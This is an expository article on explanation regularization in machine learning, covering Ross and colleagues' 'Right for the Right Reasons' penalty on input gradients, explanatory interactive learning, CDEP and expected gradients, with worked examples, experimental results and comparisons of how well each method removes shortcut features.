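# Influence and criticism of Andrew Slavin Ross's explanation regularization

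## What Ross and his co-authors proposed in 2017

Explanation regularization trains a machine-learning model to give acceptable explanations as well as correct answers. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a loss, which mostly measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels. Explanation regularization adds an explanation penalty to the loss, which grows when the model's explanation of a prediction gives weight to features that a person has marked as irrelevant.

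*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed the method that later papers call RRR for neural networks and any other model whose output has a derivative. Andrew Slavin Ross worked on the idea as a graduate student at Harvard from 2016 to 2021. He has since moved on to ocean models and then to energy analytics, according to his CV (Ross, 2024).

### The problem of shortcuts

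A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, can score well by using a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. The 2017 paper uses an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that ranked pneumonia patients by risk learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did have a lower death rate, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Anyone who used the model to decide who needed care would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

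Testing the model on held-back data, the usual safeguard, does not help here, because the held-back patients went through the same hospitals and the asthma rule works just as well on them. More tuning does not help either. In the slides for their conference talk, Ross and colleagues drew the training of a network meant to tell huskies from wolves as a search over a landscape. The search settles in a valley that is easy to find, where the network detects snow, and never reaches the better but subtler valley where it compares faces.

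### Input gradients as explanations

Penalizing an explanation during training requires one that is quick to compute and can itself be differentiated. Ross and his co-authors chose the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. For an image, each pixel gets a number that measures how the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Displayed as a picture, these numbers form a saliency map, which is any picture or list that scores how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction.

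The obvious alternative to input gradients in 2017 was LIME, a tool that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one digit image, while computing the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Ross and his co-authors gave these timings only as a sense of scale, but the gap is large enough to make LIME too slow for training, which requires explaining every annotated example repeatedly.

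The argument for the method is that if an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relies on, then forcing the explanation to match what experts know should make the model's behavior match it too. Ross and his co-authors thought input gradients were faithful almost by definition, because they give a first-order approximation of the model around the input.

### The loss

The full training objective is

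$$L(\theta,X,y,A)=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $g_{nd}$ is the input gradient of the summed log probabilities:

$$g_{nd}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial\log\hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Here $n$ indexes the $N$ training examples, $d$ the $D$ features of each example and $k$ the $K$ classes. $X$ holds the inputs, and $x_{nd}$ is feature $d$ of example $n$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns that class, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The first sum is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. The last sum, with strength $\lambda_2$, is the standard penalty on large parameters.

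The middle term is the new one. $A$ is the annotation mask, a grid of zeros and ones in which $A_{nd}=1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. The term sums the squared gradients $g_{nd}^2$ wherever the mask is 1 and multiplies the sum by a strength $\lambda_1$. An unannotated example has a row of zeros, so it adds nothing to this term.

Ross and his co-authors' first reason for summing over all classes was that it gave slightly more stable results than using the log probability of the predicted class alone. Up to its sign, the sum is $K$ times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniformly random guess, which they described in their slides as "distance from total uncertainty". The penalty therefore falls on masked features that change how certain the model is.

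A small case makes this concrete (the numbers are invented for illustration). Take a logistic model with two features and two classes, where $p$ is the probability of class 1 and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on the features. Suppose the mask marks feature 2 as irrelevant. As feature 2 grows, $\log p$ changes at the rate $w_2(1-p)$ and $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $-w_2p$, so the penalized gradient is

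$$w_2(1-p)-w_2p=w_2(1-2p)$$

With $w_2=2$ and $p=0.9$, that is −1.6, and the squared penalty is 2.56. Both are zero at $p=0.5$ for any $w_2$, because the summed log probability peaks there. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by always predicting 0.5, but if class 1 is the right answer, its cross-entropy would rise from about 0.11 to 0.69. It could also avoid the penalty without this increase. If both features equal 1 and $w_1=0.2$, shifting all the weight onto feature 1 ($w_1=2.2$, $w_2=0$) leaves $p$ at 0.9 and reduces the penalty to zero. The method is meant to produce this kind of change, in which the model gives the same answer for a different reason.

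Ross and colleagues also considered the reverse, rewarding large gradients on the features that should matter. They objected that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient, and that nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be. In the logistic model, for example, the probability $p$ itself changes with feature 2 at the rate $w_2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 on the decision boundary (the line where the two classes are equally likely) and about 0.02 once $p$ reaches 0.99. Requiring large gradients would therefore penalize the model for confident predictions even when they are correct.

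They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked features outright, on the ground that people make mistakes when they fill in masks.

The usual way to choose the strength $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, but if the validation data contain the shortcut too, this favors a model that uses it. Ross and his co-authors recommended raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about equal. In their tests, test accuracy was also highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When $\lambda_1$ was far too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing. In most of their experiments, the two terms balanced at $\lambda_1=1000$. That value does not carry over to other models. In the logistic example, it would make the penalty 2,560, compared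 with a cross-entropy of 0.11.

### The experiments

All the tests used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and datasets in which the authors knew the competing rules.

The toy color task consists of images five pixels square, divided into two classes that either of two rules can separate equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels share a color and the three top-middle pixels all differ. In the other, neither is true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. With a mask over the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule. Switching took about 1,000 annotated examples, 5% of the dataset, or 50 if annotated examples appeared in every training batch. The network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of settings in between.

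Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed for this task. With a mask over everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But a mask over only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, perhaps because the remaining rule is harder to learn (the corners can match in 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 24 ways).

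Ross and his co-authors built Iris-Cancer, a dataset of 100 rows, by joining four flower measurements from the Iris dataset to 30 measurements of breast tumors, so that either set is enough to predict the class. The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits, and 81% when they removed the Iris features from the test set. When they masked the Iris columns in training, test accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without those features. LIME would not have found this problem. In the example they show, it picked out only one important feature, which came from the tumor data.

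Decoy MNIST became a standard test for later methods. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and this network classifies 96% of its test images correctly. The decoy version adds a gray patch, four pixels by four, to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In training, the shade of the patch reveals the digit (255 minus 25 times the digit), and in testing it is random. The network classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images correctly. With the patches masked, test accuracy returned to the level of plain MNIST.

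These results clearly show that the penalty works when the mask is right and covers every example, but they are less informative about the situation practitioners face. On Iris-Cancer, one could have deleted the four columns instead. On Decoy MNIST, the patch moves from corner to corner, so each image needs its own mask, but the script that places the patches can also generate all the masks. Only the toy color task tested what happens when annotations are scarce.

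### Find-another-explanation

Often nobody knows which features are misleading, so the 2017 paper includes a second procedure, find-another-explanation, which needs no annotations. Ross and his co-authors first train a model with an empty mask. They compute its input gradients on the whole training set and mark every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one for that example. They then train a new model with those marks as the mask, so that it has to rely on other features, add its strongest features to the mask, and repeat. When accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, there are probably no more rules to find in the data. An expert then reviews the models and picks one.

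On the toy color task, the procedure found the corner rule, then the top-middle rule, and then no further rules. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered baseline accuracy, although the procedure had no information about the patches. By the last round some models had started to use the patches again, and setting $\lambda_1$ too high made the results erratic. On Iris-Cancer, later models did worse on the training data but better on the test data. Test accuracy was unstable on a fourth dataset, which contained posts from atheist and Christian newsgroups.

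An expert has to look at the explanations and recognize the patch as a decoy, because the first Decoy MNIST model would still score highest on validation data that contain the patches. Ross and his co-authors listed putting a person in the training loop among their future work.

The procedure also fails in a simple case where one class lies in the upper right quarter of a plane and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone would separate them, but a network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both, so the first round masks every feature and the search ends. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) instead trained several models together, with a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. This recovers the boundary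 for each coordinate. They warned that on images, models can satisfy the penalty by dividing up alternate pixels, which makes their gradients perpendicular without making their reasoning different.

*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tested joint training on standard tabular datasets, using the half of the points nearest the center for training and the rest for testing. On Ionosphere, a radar dataset, jointly trained networks scored 0.96 (area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.87 for networks that differed only in their random starting points. Joint training made no difference on another dataset, Sonar.

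### Limits, and Ross's later account

Ross and his co-authors conceded two weaknesses in 2017. First, masks are hard to specify when single features mean nothing to a person, as with pixels. A person can mark a patch in a known corner, but the background has no fixed coordinates. Second, input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, so they may fail to show what a confident model relies on. This probably affects people reading the gradient map more than it affects the penalty. In the logistic example, the gradient of $p$ shrinks as the model grows confident, but the penalty uses the gradient of log probabilities, which levels off near the full weight $w_2$.

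If every entry of the mask is 1, the penalty no longer encodes any knowledge and just makes the model less sensitive to its input, an idea that goes back to Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun in 1992. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez found that a close variant made image networks harder to fool with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) built against other networks, though each training step took slightly more than twice as long. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) continues this line of work and reports 51.58% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, using 60% of the computation required by the best method that trains on adversarial examples, which reached 56.12%.

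Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), describes the purpose of explanation regularization as choosing between models. When a dataset contains shortcuts, many models can fit it accurately. Explanations show which one training produced, and Ross writes that "we regularize explanations to *choose* which model to learn". By then he thought input gradients were too low-level for many of the choices people would want to make, because an abstract instruction rarely translates into pixels.

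Ross suggested penalizing sensitivity to concepts instead. In a small trial, he made images of white squares in which the size of the square and the shade of the background always varied together, then separated them in two test sets. An ordinary network scored about 75% on each. Ross first trained an encoder to represent size and shade as separate numbers, then applied the joint version of find-another-explanation to those numbers. One resulting network was nearly perfect on the first test set and at chance on the second, and the other was the reverse. The method still required annotation, because the encoder needed labels to separate the two concepts. His doctoral dissertation, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, 2021), continued in this direction, using representations that better match human concepts alongside explanations in training.

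In the thesis, Ross tried to test explanations only where he knew independently what they should be, as with the decoy patches. He thought this was essential because other researchers had begun to find methods whose explanations stayed the same when the model changed in meaningful ways. Without such a check, he warned, "we may end up rationalizing our predictions rather than explaining them".

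## The view that people can correct a model through its explanations

RRR needs an annotation mask before training starts, so somebody must already know which features to mark as irrelevant. Ross and his co-authors mostly avoided this difficulty by adding the shortcuts to the data themselves. Stefano Teso, Kristian Kersting and their colleagues instead had a person correct the model during training. Teso and Kersting introduced this framework, explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). The model shows a prediction with its explanation, a person corrects either or both, and the model trains again on the corrections.

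The best argument for XIL is that it requires much less work from the person. Few datasets come with marks on every irrelevant pixel or word, and making them for a whole dataset is slow. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that an XIL user has to deal only with the faults the model shows. The user also only has to recognize a wrong reason, without knowing what the right one would look like. That matters in science, where experts are often unsure what a valid explanation would be.

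EluciDebug, an email sorter that Todd Kulesza and colleagues built in 2015, was an encouraging precedent. It showed users which words it relied on and let them adjust the weights directly. Teso and colleagues report that it helped people understand the system and adapt it to their needs faster. But EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, whose weights are simple enough for a person to read, and nobody can edit a deep network that way.

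### The loop and its three cases

Teso and Kersting built XIL on active learning, in which a program saves labeling effort by choosing which examples a person should label, usually ones the current model is unsure about. In ordinary active learning, the person never finds out what the model made of the example. A round of XIL goes as follows:

1. The program trains a model on the labeled examples it has.
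2. It picks an unlabeled example and computes the model's prediction and an explanation.
3. The person checks both and corrects them where necessary.
4. The program adds the example and the corrections to the training data, and the next round begins.

The loop stops when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

The person's response in step 3 depends on the case. If the model is right for the right reasons, there is nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label, and Teso and Kersting don't also ask for a correction to the explanation. The new case is a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Active learning can't fix this, because the label is already correct and confirming it doesn't discourage the shortcut. In XIL, the person marks the parts of the input that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

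Early explanations can be arbitrarily bad. Teso and Kersting worried that these would draw the user's attention to the wrong parts of the example, so they suggested hiding them for the first few rounds.

### CAIPI and its counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's algorithm for this loop, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME. LIME was too slow for Ross's penalty, but CAIPI explains only one example per round, so speed matters less. Each explanation consists of the few parts of the input, such as words or image regions, that LIME's simple model uses. Because LIME relies on random sampling, its explanations can change from run to run, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it picked most often.

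The user then marks the parts that the model wrongly relied on. For each one, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example with the same label but with that part changed at random or replaced with the same part from another example of the class. If a network recognizes wolves by the snow, the copies are still labeled "wolf" but have something else where the snow was. Marking $m$ parts adds $cm$ counterexamples to the training data.

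A linear classifier shows why this works (the numbers are again invented). The classifier scores an input as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Suppose only feature 1 really matters, but the training data consist of a positive example at $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(-1,-1)$, so both features predict the label. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights, measured by $w_1^2+w_2^2$, that score every positive example at least 1 and every negative example at most −1. Here both examples impose the same condition:

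$$w_1+w_2\geq 1$$

The smallest weights that meet it are $w_1=w_2=0.5$, so the classifier relies on both features equally. Now the user marks feature 2, and CAIPI adds a positive example at $(1,-1)$ and a negative one at $(-1,1)$. These impose a further condition:

$$w_1-w_2\geq 1$$

The smallest weights that meet both conditions are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, so the classifier no longer uses feature 2. Teso and Kersting argue more generally that two counterexamples from the same original have equal scores when both lie exactly on the margin. Since they differ only in the marked feature, its weight must be zero. In practice this holds only approximately.

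RRR is meant to produce the same result through the loss, so it needs a differentiable model. CAIPI works with any retrainable model, including decision trees, but it has to store and train on more data.

Teso and Kersting compared the two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, with corner patches added like those in Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test images correctly. With one counterexample per training image it reached 82%, and with three or five it reached 85%, the same as RRR. Five counterexamples per image make the training set six times as large. The test involved no dialogue, because a script that knew the location of every patch generated the counterexamples for every image. It shows that CAIPI can use perfect corrections about as well as RRR can, but it didn't measure how many corrections a person would have to make.

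Teso and Kersting ran the full loop with a simulated user on Ross's toy color task. Counterexamples had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which kept using both the corner rule and the top-middle rule. A version that favors few nonzero weights moved clearly toward whichever rule the simulated user preferred. They concluded that feedback can steer a model toward a concept only if the model can capture that concept clearly.

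### Sugar beet leaves

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, including Teso and Kersting, applied XIL to a real scientific problem, the detection of Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them over five days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. Of the 2,410 images, 504 were of healthy leaves. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

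A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), and one trained on ordinary RGB versions reached 89%. The 99% looked suspiciously high for such a hard task. The team computed Grad-CAM maps, which are coarse saliency maps based on gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and sorted them into clusters. On infected leaves, the hyperspectral network relied on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar around infected leaves reflected light differently, so the shortcut worked on these images, but it would not work on a plant in a field.

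A plant biologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team turned this verdict into a mask for every image, with zeros on the leaf and ones everywhere else, and retrained the networks with a modified RRR penalty:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the output of the last convolutional layer and $c_k$ is a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes. The only important change from the 2017 method is that the derivative is with respect to $h$ instead of the pixels. Later layers respond to structures larger than single pixels, while still preserving information about where things are in the image. Other explanation penalties fit into the same loop. Friedrich and colleagues compared penalties and found that none was best on every test.

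All the images contained agar, so the team also made test images without the shortcut by painting over the background with an average color, which they calculated in two ways.

| Test images | Ordinary training | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
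| RGB, original | 89% | 87% |

The fall from 99% to 95% is expected when a network stops using a shortcut that still works on the test images. The rows with replaced backgrounds are better evidence, and the corrected network was more accurate in both. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the gain is 6 points with one color and 32 with the other, and 50% is no better than guessing. Schramowski and colleagues themselves warned that altered test images can change accuracy just because they differ from the training images. The corrected Grad-CAM maps now highlighted the leaf and often the spots themselves, but they are weaker evidence because the team chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the maps.

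The correction did not fully work on the RGB network. The team tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1000, and none gave acceptable explanations in all five training runs. They thought the hyperspectral network could switch to wavelengths outside the visible range, where healthy and diseased tissue differ, while the RGB data contained no such alternative to the shortcut.

The team also corrected a network trained on five classes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which some horse pictures have a source tag in the corner. This time they penalized input gradients, as in 2017. After the correction, the saliency maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Horse pictures in the test set had the tag too, so the drop doesn't mean that the corrected network is worse, but it leaves the saliency maps as the only evidence that the correction worked.

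### Whether explanations build trust

Teso and Kersting had a second reason for putting explanations in the loop: they argued that people have good grounds to trust a learning system only if they can see what it has learned and change it. In 2018 they gave a questionnaire to 17 students, who watched a simulated model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images by the color of the top two corners. The students saw the same predictions three times: without explanations, with explanations that converged on the right rule, and with explanations that never did. Six students believed the model had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, eleven when the explanations converged on it, and two when they didn't.

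Schramowski and colleagues repeated the study with 106 people and a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, showing each person only one version. People who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less than the other two groups, even though its predictions improved to 100% accuracy. But those who saw right explanations did not trust it significantly more than those who saw none. Participants did not correct anything in either study. The two studies are good evidence that people notice and mind when a model is right for the wrong reasons, but weak evidence that good explanations raise trust.

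Correcting a model may itself change how people judge it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some people only said whether the result was right, and others also had to fix the boxes. Those who fixed boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. An earlier study by the same group had found that fixing boxes lowers trust, but trust scores did not differ significantly in the expanded experiment.

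Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that mattered most. Editing these words, which is much closer to XIL, made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. In both experiments, however, participants in general thought the system became more accurate from the first round to the last, although it never changed. This poses a difficulty for XIL, which depends on users noticing whether the model is improving.

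### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Some shortcuts are impossible to mark on an image. Teso and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that highlights a red sports car. The map doesn't show whether the prediction depends on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red, because all three occupy the same pixels.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset called CLEVR-Hans3 around this problem. It consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the scenes are divided into three classes. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube is always gray in the training images and randomly colored in the test images. An ordinary image network scored 70.3% on the test images. Correcting its saliency maps so that it concentrated on the right objects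 raised the score only to 70.8%.

Their alternative was a two-stage model. The first stage turns the image into a list of objects with their size, shape, material and color, and the second classifies the scene from that list. An explanation can then refer to "gray" separately from "cube", so a user can reject one and keep the other. Correction raised this model's accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%. Pixel-level feedback can also help on such data. On a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, correcting the saliency maps raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

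Corrections to concepts can also apply to a whole dataset. A single rule that gray should never matter raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which implies that the other two lost about 13 points on average. The approach also needs a first stage that already recognizes the concepts, which Stammer and colleagues trained on labeled scenes.

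### Corrections from real people

Almost all of these corrections came from software. Teso and Kersting's simulated user was always right and never missed anything, and Stammer and colleagues supplied the true class rules. Even in the sugar beet study, the biologist gave one verdict and the team applied it to every image. Schramowski and colleagues conceded that XIL assumes both the explanations and the feedback are faithful. The assumption about explanations is disputed. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, for example, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) call saliency scores a poor signal to optimize. Recent studies with real users test the assumption about feedback.

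*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), by Pesenti, Tentori, Teso and colleagues, tested whether seeing many errors early or late biases people's corrections. Across two experiments, 713 people checked a fictitious model's explanations, which were boxes on blurred photographs showing where the model had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. The researchers found only small and inconsistent effects of when the errors appeared. On average, the final boxes covered 76% of the face in one experiment and 78% in the other.

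Pesenti and colleagues consider this high quality, and it probably is, given such blurry pictures and so little time. But coverage was only 62% on the harder images in the first experiment, so a mask made from the average box would mark over a third of the face as irrelevant. Coverage was also lower when the model's box was wrong (69% in both experiments) than when it was right (80% and 84%), and XIL depends on people correcting wrong explanations. No real model learned from these boxes, so the study doesn't show how much such errors would matter.

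Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, retrained models on real feedback, though from only six people. They used concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a set of readable concepts and then classify it from the scores. The users marked concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" or "forest" in a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds. The method, CBDebug, then gives more weight to training images in which the marked concepts and the label don't go together, such as a waterbird on land. It also mixes pictures of the marked concepts into other images while keeping those images' labels, much as CAIPI does with its counterexamples.

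On the Waterbirds dataset, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 71.9% to 79.4% for one model and from 25.8% to 51.9% for another, although results for the second varied widely between sessions. Deleting the marked concepts without retraining lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy to 13.9%. For the first model, Enouen and Galhotra also tried ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that is closer to RRR because it penalizes the network for responding to the marked image patches. It left worst-group accuracy nearly unchanged, at 71.6%.

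These results support Teso and Kersting's view most directly, since real people found real shortcuts and the models improved. The users went through a list of concepts once, which is far less work than marking pixels in each image. Enouen and Galhotra also had a large language model mark the concepts for the second model, and accuracy on the worst group reached 58.3%, at least as good as with the six people. A person may therefore not be needed when a shortcut is as easy to name as a beach behind a bird.

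## The view that input gradients are the wrong explanation to penalize

An explanation penalty can use explanations other than input gradients. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept the aim of RRR but replaced the input gradients. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), penalizes scores for whole groups of features.

The main argument for CDEP is that an input gradient measures a network's sensitivity to one feature at a time. A network can depend heavily on a colored sticker in a photograph while hardly responding to a change in any one of the sticker's thousands of pixels. CDEP instead computes a single score for the whole sticker and penalizes that score.

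Rieger and colleagues also object to RRR's computational demands. Its penalty contains a gradient, so training has to compute gradients of gradients, which they say more than doubles the memory needed for a given network and batch of examples. CDEP computes its scores in an ordinary forward pass. It can also freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few, without computing gradients for the frozen layers.

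### How contextual decomposition works

Contextual decomposition tracks a chosen group of features through the network. It splits the activations at each layer $i$ into a sum $\beta_i + \gamma_i$, where $\beta_i$ comes from the group and $\gamma_i$ comes from everything else. At the input, $\beta_0$ holds the values of the group's features and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma_0$ holds the rest.

Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, set out the rules for common layers. For a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the method first multiplies each part by $W$, which gives $p=W\beta_{i-1}$ and $q=W\gamma_{i-1}$. It then divides the bias between them in proportion to their sizes:

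$$\beta_i=p+\frac{|p|}{|p|+|q|}\,b,\qquad \gamma_i=q+\frac{|q|}{|p|+|q|}\,b$$

A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, handles the group as if it were alone and assigns the remainder to $\gamma$:

$$\beta_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}),\qquad \gamma_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1})-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

At the last layer, $\beta$ is the group's share of the logits, the class scores that the network then converts into probabilities.

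Suppose a network that rates film reviews contains the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the review contains "good" and $x_2$ is 1 if it contains "not". For "not good", the unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)=0$. Both input gradients are zero, because a slight change to either input leaves the unit off. Contextual decomposition gives "good" a score of 2, "not" a score of 0, and the two together a score of 0. The pair's score is 2 less than the sum of the two words' scores, which shows that "not" cancels "good".

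The CDEP loss adds a penalty on these scores to the cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta)=\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\left\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $i$ indexes the examples, $S$ runs over the groups that the user has selected, and $t_{i,S}$ is the score each group should have, which is zero for a shortcut. Rieger and colleagues put the scores on a probability scale before comparing them.

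CDEP can also set a higher target, which makes a network rely more on a feature. Ross and his co-authors had decided against doing this. Rieger and colleagues tried it on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. They trained the network to rely more on race together with other features, such as age, whose distribution differs between Black and white defendants. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network marked for jail fell from 47% to 39%. Removing race from the network's inputs lowered it only to 44%.

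### The evidence for CDEP

Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP with RRR and with expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over many inputs.

| Test | Ordinary training | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, accuracy | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Decoy MNIST, accuracy | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Skin images without patches, AUC | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | not run |

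The best evidence for Rieger and colleagues' view is their experiment on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own color in training and the test images invert the colors. They penalized the scores of randomly sampled single pixels, which are enough to reveal the color, but not the scores of larger groups, which are needed to recognize a shape. An input gradient measures a pixel's effect in the presence of all the others, so it can't separate the pixel's color from its role in a shape. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave every image the same answer. Rieger and colleagues' method reached 31%, which is still a poor score for reading digits, and they acknowledged that converting the images to one color channel would solve the task.

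All three methods worked on Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is a separate patch. CDEP was slower than RRR here, taking 17.1 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 11.2, and it used more memory.

The skin cancer test used 21,654 photographs from the ISIC archive. Colorful patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Rieger and colleagues located the patches with image-segmentation software and trained the last layers of VGG16, a network already trained on ordinary photographs. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC (where 0.5 is chance) from 0.87 to 0.89, while RRR lowered it to 0.75.

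This is weak evidence against RRR, because memory limits restricted RRR to batches of 16 images, higher learning rates made training fail, and Rieger and colleagues could not search more widely for good settings. It is also modest evidence for CDEP, because simply dropping the training images with patches gave 0.88. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network also relied on rulers, another shortcut, which nobody had marked. Rulers appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

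### Expected gradients and the argument about cost

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, also thought input gradients were the wrong choice, but because of a weakness that Ross and his co-authors had conceded: they can vanish where the output has leveled off. Their alternative, expected gradients, gives feature $i$ the score

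$$\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method picks a random point on the line between $x'$ and $x$, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the two values of the feature. Because the method samples gradients along the whole line, a feature can get a high score even if the output is flat at $x$. One random draw per example is enough during training.

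In benchmarks on synthetic data, expected gradients was much better than plain gradients at finding the features that raise a model's output (3.73 compared with 0.10, and 0.03 for random scores). The gap was much smaller on a test that measures only the size of a feature's effect (0.91 compared with 0.84, and 0.59 for random scores). The second result is more relevant to RRR, because RRR squares its gradients and so ignores their sign.

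In a later version of their paper, Erion and colleagues objected that CDEP needs custom rules for each type of layer. These rules may be difficult or impossible to write for some architectures, including those that use attention, as today's language models do. Gradient penalties work on any differentiable network. Erion and colleagues also repeated the skin cancer test but trained all of VGG16, and found that both RRR and expected gradients ran faster than CDEP and used less memory. CDEP had been fast in the original test because Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers and computed their outputs in advance. Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP will probably be more efficient under those conditions if the user needs scores for only a few groups.

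### A comparison of six methods

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared RRR and CDEP with four other methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. The team included Schramowski and Kersting, who had helped develop XIL. Three of the six methods came from their own group, including CAIPI's counterexamples and the Grad-CAM version of RRR.

RRR did at least as well as CDEP on both decoy tasks. On Decoy MNIST, RRR reached 98.8% accuracy and CDEP 97.1%. On a version with pictures of clothing, RRR reached 89.4%, about the same as a network trained on images without patches, and CDEP reached 76.7%. On skin images, none of the six methods beat the 88.4% accuracy of ordinary training. RRR scored 88.1%, so it did not cause the drop in performance that Rieger and colleagues had reported, though they measured AUC instead of accuracy.

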